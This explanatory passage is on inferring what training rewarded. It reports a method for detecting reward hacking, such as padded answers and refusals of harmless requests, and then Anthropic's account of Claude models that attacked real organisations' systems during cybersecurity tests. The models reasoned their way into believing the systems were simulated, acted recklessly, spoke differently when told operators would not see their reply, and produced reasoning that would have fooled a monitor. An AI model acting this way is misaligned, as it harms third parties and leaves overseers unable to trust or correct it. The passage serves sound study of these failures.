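Suppose training raises the probability of a long answer from 10% to 40% and lowers that of a short answer from 90% to 60%. The trained model still gives short answers more often, so an observer who saw only that model would infer that it prefers them. Comparing the model before and after training gives the long answer a reward about 1.8 higher than the short one, because the comparison measures how training changed the probabilities.

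The method needs only text sampled from two models, not the original reward, the training records or access to the models' internal activity. Beigi and colleagues do look inside a network, but it is the scoring network they trained themselves. They break its score into simpler features, then flag those unusually active in known examples of hacking.

Beigi and colleagues first tested the method on five reward models they already had. The inferred rewards ranked responses similarly to the real ones, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed with them on the better of two responses 84% to 88% of the time. When they trained new models on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons.

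The hacking tests covered three cases. The figures below give the probability that a score ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| case | inferred hacking features | score from the training reward | simple rule, such as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| artificial flaw in the reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| needlessly long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
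| refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Penalising the features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The method's main limitation is that it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. Someone must already know what the shortcut looks like, so the method may miss a new one. It also can't show why the model takes the shortcut. One model might pad its answers to please a scorer, and another because it mistakenly thinks longer answers are more accurate. If they produced the same text, the method would infer the same reward for both. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and aim only for one that explains what training changed.

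### A false belief or disregard for harm

Several of Anthropic's Claude models took risky shortcuts outside any study of values when they broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a fictional exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At that stage, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated.

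In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which covered a fourth case, and withdrew that explanation. The company acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on "what Claude said it believed". It now identified two faults: biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To check whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it each piece of evidence separately. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the situation led it not to.

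Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence. If a false belief was causing the harmful behaviour, correcting the belief should have stopped it. At one of these restart points, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that they were or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model took the risky action in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs.

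Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the model and harming a real system is worth −h. The model goes ahead if h times the probability that the system is real is below 10. If it thinks that probability is 5%, going ahead shows only that h is below 200. If it still goes ahead at 50%, h must be below 20. The edited evidence works in the same way, although what the model writes isn't a direct measure of the probability it acts on.

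The model never continued with the original plan when an added line said outright that the system was live and on the public internet, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In the example, stopping at a probability near 100% would put h above 10. The model could also be following a rule against attacking real systems, regardless of how it weighs the harm.

Some of the behaviour may reflect neither belief nor values. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue what it had recently been doing, much like the repetition bias in the PBM.

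The same kinds of test gave different results for two other models. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica, but stopped when it recognised a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the systems were real, and never stopped when the statement said they were simulated. Its belief clearly affected whether it stopped, even though it had reached that belief through a biased reading of the evidence. It also gave up the task readily when the instructions allowed it to do so without penalty.

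Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, so believing it was in a simulation can't explain the attack. It assumed the company was part of the exercise and hardly checked. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was largely about permission, but attacking a real company with so little checking was also reckless.

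Asking the models directly was less informative. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't see the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these as weak evidence because the tools can produce false readings. A new automated monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model argued persuasively that everything was simulated.

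These experiments are also limited because they restarted the models partway through, with earlier harmful actions already in the record, and because another model supplied some of the computer systems' replies. Anthropic therefore built a full simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated. In this test they were right, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do to a system they thought was real.

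Even the reruns can't fully separate a false belief from disregard for harm, because disregard for harm can produce the false belief. An agent that badly wants to finish a task may interpret the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The traveller at the fork, for example, might decide that the shortcut is safe because it is the quickest way home. Telling the traveller the true odds might change the choice, but it wouldn't show how much indifference to illness had contributed to the mistake.
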